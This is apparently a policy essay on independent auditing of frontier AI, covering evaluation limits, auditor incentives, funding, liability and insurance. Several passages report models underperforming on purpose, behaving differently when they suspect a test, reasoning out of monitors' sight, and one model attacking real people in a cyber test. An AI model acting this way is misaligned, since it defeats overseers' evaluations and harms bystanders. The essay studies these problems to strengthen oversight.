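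The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

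These conclusions fit together, as a rough formula shows:

risk = chance the model is able to cause a catastrophe × chance it would try × chance the safeguards fail

In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause harm, a 20% chance of trying to if it is able, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall risk is low, at 0.1%, even though a 20% chance of trying is far from zero. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able, and its motives and the safeguards stay the same, the risk rises to 5%. The real risk would probably be higher, because a more able model would also be more likely to get past the safeguards.

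METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little support for similar claims about their successors. The argument from limited ability was not conclusive even for the July models. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend in earlier models.

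The outside evaluator's reasons are more useful to an official than its verdict, which shows only that it agreed with the company. The reasons would justify leaving the July models in use while asking for much better evidence before the next big increase in ability. If a later model caused harm, an investigator could also ask what Anthropic had done about its monitoring after October.

In a related area, evaluators with more access reached the same broad verdict. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluators had a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

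### What each regime needs from the work

An official deciding on a release and an official investigating a breach would read METR's review differently. Their needs differ on almost every point:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Early enough to change the model or delay it | Tied to the release or the incident, perhaps years earlier |
| Object | The version the developer plans to release, with its safeguards | The version people used, and what the company knew and did |
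| Criterion | Whether the risk is acceptable | Whether the developer broke a law, a promise or its own framework |
| Strength of proof | Good enough for a decision by a deadline, and probabilities will do | Strong enough to survive the developer's lawyers and experts |
| Reader | Testing officials and the people who approve the release | Investigators, courts and the developer's defence team |
| Confidentiality | Tests and dangerous results stay secret | The accused developer must see enough to answer |
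| Record-keeping | At least until the next version, for comparison | As long as a case is possible, often ten years in the EU |

The easiest part of a pre-release test to reuse is its records: the dated plan, a digital fingerprint of the version tested, the model's answers, and what the developer did about each finding. An investigator would want these more than any other part of the test, and nobody can recreate them if the evaluator discards them after launch.

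If testers show in February that a version of a model can help novices, that finding still holds for the same version in October. A failure to find an ability is less durable, because better methods in October may reveal one that the February testers missed. The February report would then be useful only as proof that the developer took care.

An evaluator's pre-release opinion can seldom be reused in a later enforcement investigation. A conclusion that the risk is acceptable does not establish whether the developer kept its promise to run an eight-week trial, so an investigator would have to check the records.

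Using secret tests in an investigation can also make them hard to reuse. If an investigator relies on a set of biology questions, the developer's experts will want to see them, and after that the questions may be useless for testing new models. An evaluator can keep a second set of similar difficulty for disputes, but writing it costs money, and someone has to show that the two sets are equally hard. The original contract should also specify what happens if a regulator asks for the file, because otherwise the evaluator may have promised the developer secrecy that it can't legally keep.

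### Abilities that the tests miss

An evaluator who puts in too little effort will underestimate a model. The model may need better instructions, more computing time, suitable software or extra training to perform at its full ability. A criminal group might spend months making these improvements, while an AAL-1 evaluator has weeks. METR said of its June test that a more confident assessment would have needed more time, evaluations and information from Anthropic.

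The best remedy is to give evaluators a version of the model without safeguards, permission to train it further, ample computing power, and the developer's own best results for comparison. If the developer's staff got a much higher score, the evaluator knows its methods missed some of what the model can do.

No amount of effort proves that a model lacks a hidden ability. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Examining the model's internal activity may reveal this, but the methods are new. Brundage and colleagues include such an investigation at AAL-2. Careful evaluators report how hard they tried to find an ability and don't claim that the model cannot do something.

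### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the results give an evaluator little evidence of how it behaves with customers. The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in one pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Anthropic uses a narrower measure, looking for signs inside the model that it is treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because noticing a test is a problem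 for the evaluator only if it changes how the model behaves.

The size of that effect can greatly change how strong a claim a test supports. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test scenarios but considers in 960 of them that it may be under test. If suspicion makes no difference, the formula for repeated failures puts the rate of bad behaviour below 0.3%. If suspicion always makes the model behave, only the other 40 scenarios are informative, and the limit rises to 7.2%, 24 times as high.

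Reading the model's written reasoning helps to identify the informative cases, but it may not help for long. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong school competitor about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, they may also more often recognise a test without this showing in their written reasoning.

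This is part of a wider decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to warn that the foundations of auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

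Evaluators can make tests harder to detect by basing them on real work, with data and software responses that don't contradict each other. But realistic tests become more expensive to build as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies, and an evaluation of a catastrophe can never be entirely real. Evidence from actual use can supplement these tests. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use and sends AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). An outside assessor would need access to those records, and a new model will have few of them before release.

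Evaluators should also not excuse bad behaviour because the model seemed to think its situation was simulated. During a UK AISI cyber test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model holds such beliefs. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is in a simulation deserves much less weight.

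### Tests that wear out

Once models pass nearly all of a test, it can no longer distinguish the most capable ones. If two models both score 98%, one may be far more dangerous than the other. METR's 38 tasks and Apollo's sabotage tests were already too easy to measure the limits of recent models' abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated.

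The natural response is to build harder tests, but these take longer and cost more to build. If a task takes a human expert three weeks, measuring how ten experts perform takes thirty weeks of skilled work, and a new model may pass the test soon after it is ready. Keeping the questions private helps a test stay useful for longer by limiting how much models train on them, but the test can still become too easy as models improve.

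Evaluators therefore turn to other evidence, such as trends across models or surveys of staff who use them. METR objected to Anthropic's February survey because of, among other things, its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the absence of public reports of the model automating a whole field. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Combining several weak sources is reasonable when there is nothing better, but it makes the verdict depend more on the evaluator's judgment.

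### Updates after the audit

Even an excellent assessment describes a product that may soon change. The developer can leave the model alone and still alter its instructions, filters, memory or access to other software, and any of these may change the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Suppose a developer makes one such change a week, and each has a 1% chance of making an important finding untrue. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

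1 − 0.99^52 = 41%

An annual audit alone would therefore be out of date before the next one in about two cases out of five. Publication adds to the delay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the four weeks to 16 March but appeared in May, so its findings were at least six weeks old when the public read them.

The paper's remedy is to check faster-changing things more often. An assessor can review slow-moving things like management and safety culture periodically, look again after each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. The report should list the assumptions behind each finding, such as a particular version and filter, and the finding should lapse automatically when any of them stops being true.

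Deciding which changes should invalidate an assessor's opinion is difficult. An opinion would not stay valid for long if every adjustment counted, but a developer allowed to decide which ones count would have a reason to call them minor. A contract can list the changes that always require a retest, such as a new model, additional software access or a weaker filter, and let the assessor inspect a sample of the rest.

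Automatic expiry also works only if somebody notices the change. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. No update notice mentioned the gap, so an assessor relying on the developer to report changes would have missed it too. Assessors could catch some of these gaps sooner by regularly testing the live product, but only in the areas they choose to test.

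## Who pays the auditor and who bears the cost of a wrong opinion

An assessor who misses a gap in a developer's safeguards seldom bears the consequences. The developer chooses the assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. Officials, customers, insurers and the public rely on the opinion, but they cannot easily tell careful work from careless work until something goes wrong, which may take decades if the risk is a rare catastrophe.

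The auditor's temptation fits into a simple formula. An auditor who thinks only of money will report a serious failing if

q · L > d · m · T

where q is the chance that someone later exposes a false clean opinion, and L is what the auditor would then lose. On the other side, d is how much a bad opinion raises the chance of losing the client, m is the yearly profit from that client, and T is the number of years the client would otherwise have stayed.

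Suppose the $667,000 Illinois audit in the earlier example earns the auditor a profit of $130,000 a year. If an unfavorable opinion raises the chance of losing a five-year client by 50 percentage points, giving one costs the auditor $325,000 on average. With a 2% chance of exposure, leniency is more profitable unless exposure would cost the auditor more than $16.25 million. That threshold falls to about $1.6 million if the chance of exposure is 20%.

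The formula leaves out auditors' consciences and professional pride, but it shows what reformers can change. They can take the choice of auditor away from the client, which lowers d; check the auditor's work, which raises q; or make a wrong opinion more expensive, which raises L.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such changes work comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a new way of hiring and paying pollution auditors.

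From 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. Yet plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

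The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
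- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The results for particles in boiler smoke show what had been going on. Auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

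| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, where they did not have to please the plants, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

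Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its responses when a plant was only slightly over.

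The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

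### What carries over to frontier AI

Gujarat required auditors to be certified and rotated, and they could lose their licences, but they still invented pollution readings because the plants chose and paid them. This is worrying for AI because the Illinois and California laws on AI audits contain fewer safeguards than Gujarat's rules did.

Assigning auditors would work for AI too, with some changes. A Gujarat auditor needed about one day per visit, while an auditor of a frontier developer may need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, and give financial audits as an example. Three years seems about right for a frontier developer.

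Repeat checks of AI models are harder because no instrument measures catastrophic risk. A second evaluator can put the same questions to the same version of a model, or read a sample of the same transcripts, and see whether the results match. But two evaluators who disagree about whether the overall risk is low cannot settle it by measuring again. Paying the first evaluator a bonus for agreeing with the second would do harm, because it would penalize the first for finding a flaw that the second missed.

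Planted flaws are a better basis for rewarding auditors, because whoever plants them knows what the auditor should find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This is awkward to arrange in a textile mill but fairly easy with a copy of a model.

Checks also need to be more frequent because there are so few developers. If Illinois has five audits a year and someone repeats a random 20% of them, an auditor with one client will be checked once every five years on average. Repeating part of every audit would be better. If each partial repeat took a quarter of the original effort, all five would cost about $830,000 a year, which is trivial for companies of this size.

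Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests this is not enough. In Gujarat, honest reports changed behaviour only where unfavourable ones led to serious penalties. A truthful Illinois audit may change little if the developer risks only a $1 million fine.

### Enron's auditor and Europe's platform audits

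Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

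Andersen had about 85,000 employees and a reputation built over nearly 90 years, so L in the formula was very large. But the partners who handled Enron's account got much of the benefit from keeping the client satisfied, while the whole firm shared the risk. A large firm's reputation is therefore weaker protection than it seems.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created a board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies, banned them from selling most kinds of consulting to audit clients, and made a committee of directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring them. The audited company still pays the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but Congress did not require it. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors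 had too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they examined. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the figure overstates the problem, but it suggests that auditors need permanent inspection, and nobody inspects AI auditors in this way.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison, because its auditors also examine complicated software that few outsiders understand. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor may not sell the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

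The first reports appeared in late 2024, and auditors did criticise the companies that had hired them, but the reports were uneven. The Act does not define measurable tests for duties such as reducing "systemic risk", so auditors relied heavily on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. On systemic risk, they mostly checked whether a platform had a process for assessing it and did little to measure the harm themselves. Some gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, although these were the duties most in doubt. A single negative conclusion also makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one minor breach gets the same overall opinion as one with twenty.

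Illinois lets each frontier AI developer write the framework that its auditor checks it against, so an audit could easily hold a developer to a weak framework. Changing who pays the auditor would not fix that.

### Five ways to pay

| Model | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | The developer | Lenient evaluators get more repeat work |
| Levy or pooled fund | The fund | The companies that pay may control the fund or leave it |
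| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | There may be too few evaluators to choose from |
| Philanthropy | Donors and the evaluator | The money may stop, and the developer can refuse access |
| Government contract | An agency | Budgets are small and depend on politics |

Most current proposals have the developer pay the auditor, because this needs no new institution and can start at once. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this arrangement with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities shopped for the agency that would rate them well, and agencies competing for their business had a reason to oblige. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient AI auditors, but Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, replies that this requires officials who can second-guess technical judgments. Governments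 with enough such officials would have less need for private auditors.

An official who cannot evaluate a frontier model can still see that an evaluator found two of ten planted flaws. A multi-year contract that the developer cannot cancel would also help, because an unfavorable opinion in the first year would no longer put the second year's fee at risk. The auditor would still worry about renewal when the contract ends.

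Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund that would choose and pay assessors, so that no developer chooses or pays its own. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference. At 2025 spending levels, each leading company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million a year.

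A much lower rate would probably cover the work. Five developers at the bottom of the range would contribute about $50 million, while the earlier estimates of legally driven demand ran from $6 million to $70 million, with the upper figure falling to $29 million if governments accepted one another's reports. The bigger problem is that the fund would be voluntary and would start under the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. A company that disliked its assessor's findings could stop paying, which a levy set by law would prevent. Anthropic's June framework also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer.

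The Federation of American Scientists goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits, as the Gujarat researchers did, and be financed by an opt-in industry fee. It would not simply leave the job to a regulator because, according to its memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would have direct government oversight, so an administration that wanted to favour or punish a developer might pressure it too. The opt-in fee also has the same weakness as the voluntary fund.

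There may also be few or no suitable evaluators to assign. Suppose five evaluators can do the work, and a rule excludes any that has worked for the developer in the past year. If three of them have, and one of the others has no free staff, the clearinghouse can assign only the one that remains. Random assignment achieves little until there are more qualified evaluators, which is a good reason to spend some of the money on new ones.

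Philanthropy supports several of the leading evaluators today and paid for much of the campaign for audits. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal by January, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The full $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. Donors are not always neutral, although they have no product to protect as a developer does. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain from more audits, and current and former employees of frontier developers, whose money METR refuses. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain a large field. Donations also don't give a nonprofit the right to see a model, which must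 come from a law or a contract.

An evaluator under government contract answers to a client that, at least in principle, wants to know the truth. These contracts have brought in little money so far, as the EU's €9.08 million tender and CAISI's uncertain budget show. An evaluator that relies on one agency also becomes beholden to it. Ministers who want a domestic company to succeed may be reluctant to commission a test that would embarrass that company.

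The best arrangement for compulsory audits is probably a mandatory levy on developers, with a public body that assigns the evaluators and repeats part of their work. The assignment matters more than the levy. Duflo and colleagues argue that paying auditors from a central fund without assigning them would still let industrial plants shop for a favourable auditor. Developers should still be free to hire anyone for their own tests, as long as they don't present the results as the legally required audit.

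### What a careless auditor owes to strangers

An auditor that does bad work breaks its contract with the developer. But the developer may be happy with the work, and anyone the work harms has no contract with the auditor.

American courts have been reluctant to let people who did not hire an auditor sue it for financial losses. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender that had relied on a careless audit sue the accountants for negligence, though it allowed a claim for fraud. The judges feared that one mistake could expose accountants to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of. Many states now allow a negligence claim if the auditor knew that a particular person, or a small group, would use the report for a particular purpose. Under that rule, a bank could sue if an auditor wrote a report to help it decide whether to buy a model, but an investor who found the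 summary on the developer's website probably could not.

The rules are more generous to claimants when someone is physically hurt. In 1969 a California appeal court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine whose seal of approval had helped sell them. More generally, someone who takes on safety work for another can be liable for physical harm to outsiders if carelessness increased the danger, or if people relied on the work being done properly.

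Victims in the pathogen example would still find it hard to win, because they would need to prove that a careful auditor would have found the flaw in the safeguards and that someone would then have fixed it or stopped the release. A narrow scope protects the auditor as well as the developer, since an auditor hired only to confirm that an eight-week trial took place could reply that testing the model was never part of the job.

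### The breast-implant cases against TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, was the notified body that checked PIP's quality system. It announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV.

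One German patient claimed €40,000, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may break the rules must take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court left the question of whether patients can claim compensation to national law. The patient lost because the German courts found no sign that should have alerted TÜV. In a different case in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that patients can in principle sue a notified body that neglects its duties. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too.

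For more than a decade, neither TÜV nor the patients knew what a careless certificate would cost, largely because the law did not specify what an inspector had to do. The EU has since required unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices at least once every five years. Legislators could avoid some of this uncertainty for AI by stating which records an auditor must sample, whether the auditor must test the model, and when the auditor must investigate further. The Illinois Act specifies little of this. Under the European court's approach, an auditor who learned that transcripts were missing from the developer's search could not simply ignore them.

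Even if evaluators owed victims a clear duty, victims would recover little, because evaluators are even less able than developers to pay large damages. A claim for $10 billion against a firm of 40 people would bankrupt the firm and give the victims almost nothing. Fear of such a claim could drive small evaluators out of the field, while large accounting firms stayed in and limited their opinions to questions they could answer safely. The commenter who told NTIA that audits should stick to yes-or-no questions had this liability in mind. But the most useful part of METR's work on Anthropic was the kind of judgment that an auditor afraid of liability would leave out.

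Capping auditors' liability is a reasonable compromise. Germany limits what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million, with no limit for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. An AI law could set a lower cap for small evaluators and require them to insure up to it. It should also bar developers from promising to cover an auditor's liability, because the auditor would then pay no damages for a wrong opinion.

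### Legal protection for developers that pass

Some proposals would give developers a reason to volunteer for audits by reducing their liability if they pass. An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The final law left out the immunity.

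The strength of the protection makes a big difference to what a developer does after it has its certificate. The developer in the earlier example has $2 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, so it expects to lose $20 million in lawsuits. Suppose that it has just passed its audit and could now spend another $4 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk:

| Effect of the certificate | Expected liability | What the safeguard saves | Does the developer buy it? |
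|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Halves the victims' chance of winning | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Society would gain $50 million from the safeguard in every row. Weil makes the same objection, that a shield replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the shield. A shield also makes a lenient auditor far more valuable, because a developer that shops around gets a more favorable report even without protection, but with full immunity it also saves $20 million.

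Supporters of a shield can answer that a developer with no reason to volunteer may skip the audit. Without a shield, a developer's main reasons to use California's scheme are reputation and customer demand. Connecticut has chosen a middle course. Weil reports that its pilot programme allows up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

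Partial protection from liability is defensible if the audit is demanding and the auditor is independent. Frontier AI audits don't yet meet either condition, so California was right to drop the liability shield. Where audits are compulsory, as in Illinois, the main argument for a shield no longer applies.

### Insurance in place of an auditor the developer chooses

Weil would give the auditor's role to an insurer. A law would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, and insurers would set the premiums. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money on claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the client to a competitor. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an auditor, but it would lose money if they were wrong.

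Insurers have funded safety testing in other industries. Fire insurers backed what became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was new and they stood to lose money if buildings burned. American car insurers fund the institute that crash-tests cars. The TÜV companies grew out of 19th-century boiler inspection associations, and the first, founded after a fatal explosion at a German brewery in 1865, also insured the boilers. By the time of the implant scandal, TÜV Rheinland was paid by the manufacturer and had no duty to pay for the implants if they failed.

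Weil's plan would make officials' job easier because they would not have to judge any model themselves. They would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole developer. The insurer would reconsider the price after a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights or an unexpected new ability, which would help with the problem of audits going out of date. Developers whose models were hard to assess would pay more, so they would have a reason to be more open about them.

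Insurers, however, are excluding AI from companies' policies. State regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to do so, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The few specialist AI policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, about 3% of the cost of the $10 billion accident in the example. Most of these exclusions concern ordinary businesses that use AI, but insurers' reasons for them also apply to developers.

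Insurers use nine criteria to judge whether they can cover a risk, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, finds that generative AI clearly fails three. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see how their customers use and control AI. Insurers also normally rely on only a few customers having a bad year at the same time, but when everyone uses the same few models, one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

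Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer doesn't need the exact probability, only a price it is willing to stand behind. This is a good answer for accidents that an insurer can afford. It fails for the rarest and largest ones, as Weil concedes. Two risks with the same expected harm show why, if the insurer's policy pays at most $1 billion:

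| Risk | Expected harm | Insurer's expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $10 billion in harm | $100 million | $10 million |
| 0.01% chance of $1 trillion in harm | $100 million | $100,000 |

The insurer would spend $1 million investigating the first risk but would lose money by spending that much on the second, even though society has just as much at stake. It could also ignore the second risk for decades and still appear well run.

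Even for smaller risks, competition does not always make insurers careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for the AI Underwriting Company, lists cases in which insurers underpriced cover to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. The paper reaches a rather different conclusion from Weil's. It argues that insurers add little safety for small risks and faulty products, because customers and courts already punish companies for those. Insurers could add the most safety for catastrophes that hit outsiders, but only if the law forces developers to buy that cover and encourages a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The paper also argues that the law should forbid a developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owns.

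So Weil expects insurers to do best on losses they can afford, but according to the paper they are needed most where losses are largest. Both can be right, and together they suggest compulsory insurance up to a high limit, with some other arrangement for losses above it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make all frontier developers pay for a catastrophe that one of them causes. The US nuclear industry has a similar scheme, in which every reactor operator contributes after a serious accident at any reactor. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate company and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. Weil would also let courts award heavy damages after near misses, while the developer still exists to pay them.

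Each of these would put more money at risk, but none removes the need for someone to examine the models. CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations because insurers cannot assess the risk by themselves. The realistic choice is therefore mainly about which of the two, auditor or insurer, the developer gets to pick. A mutual insurer owned by five or six developers could assign outside evaluators to its members and pay the evaluators from premiums. This would work much like a pooled fund, except that every member would lose money if an evaluator had been too lenient with one of the others. Because the members would also be rivals, each would have to trust the mutual not to share what evaluators saw with the others.

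## How one firm could serve both regimes

Few organisations can test frontier models, so some will be approached both by developers before a release and by regulators after something has gone wrong. A firm could reasonably do both kinds of work, but not for the same developer. The EU may require stricter separation than this.

### What a combined firm gains

The main attraction of serving both regimes is steadier work. A private firm with the same 16 specialists and uneven demand as in the earlier CAISI example could not carry work over from busy months to quiet ones, so on average 27% of its specialists' time would go unused. That is about 52 person-months a year, which would cost the firm $1.7 million. An Illinois audit takes 20 person-months on the earlier assumptions, so the unused time could in theory cover two and a half audits.

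The real saving would be smaller, because a virologist may be a poor judge of whether a safety committee had enough authority, and an audit team can't stop its work each time a new model arrives. Audits are still easier to schedule than release tests, because Illinois sets no deadline for the report. Investigations are as unpredictable as releases, so they are less useful than audits for filling the gaps between release tests.

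A combined firm also needs only one secure laboratory. Suppose a laboratory fit to hold unreleased models costs $3 million a year, and the market provides 15 engagements, as in the earlier low case. One laboratory would add $200,000 to the cost of each engagement. If three firms each built their own, they would add $600,000, more than twice the assumed cost of a release test.

A team that tested a developer's model in February would also begin a later audit knowing which versions exist and who keeps the logs. If that saved a five-person audit team one month out of four, the audit would cost about $167,000 less. The firm's tests might improve too, because investigators see how safeguards fail in real use and can tell their colleagues what to look for.

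### Self-review, divided loyalty and leaked secrets

Self-review can arise even if no accident occurs. The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer's safety framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The annual auditor checks whether the developer did what the framework describes. A firm that ran those assessments and later became the auditor would have to judge whether its own work matched the framework.

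California's AB 1405 may cover this case, because it bars auditors from examining a control they materially operated. If a developer's framework forbids release until an outside firm has tested the model, that firm appears to be operating a control. A broader clause, as CalMatters summarises it, covers any interest or relationship "that would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence. No court has interpreted either provision, so a cautious firm would assume that both apply.

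Divided loyalty is harder to write rules for. A firm that hopes to win a developer's business has a reason to be lenient with that developer when working for a regulator. It may also be lenient with the developer's rivals, since every potential client can see how hard the firm argues for a regulator. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" for now because the field is so undeveloped.

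Secrets can leak in both directions between a firm's regulator and developer clients. A regulator's expert learns which hidden questions officials plan to ask, and a colleague at the same firm could use that knowledge to prepare a developer for the test. Developers show evaluators unflattering early results so that they can fix problems before launch. A developer that expects its evaluator to appear for the regulator next year will show it less, which will make the release test worse.

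There is also a case for staying small and specialized. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) advises AI auditors to concentrate on one or two subfields, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose their clients and funding. A firm that wants to test for bioweapons risks, attack safeguards, audit boards and testify in court would be going against the advice to concentrate on one or two subfields.

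### A clearance in February and an incident in October

Suppose a firm tests a model in February and reports that it gives novices no meaningful help in making a pathogen. The developer releases the model, and in October police discover that someone with no laboratory training has used its help to grow a dangerous bacterium at home. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator wants an expert to explain what went wrong.

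The February trial may have been too weak, the developer may have changed the model or its filters afterwards, or the user may have found a trick that no reasonable tester would have tried. Only a weak trial would embarrass the firm, so it has a reason to prefer the other explanations.

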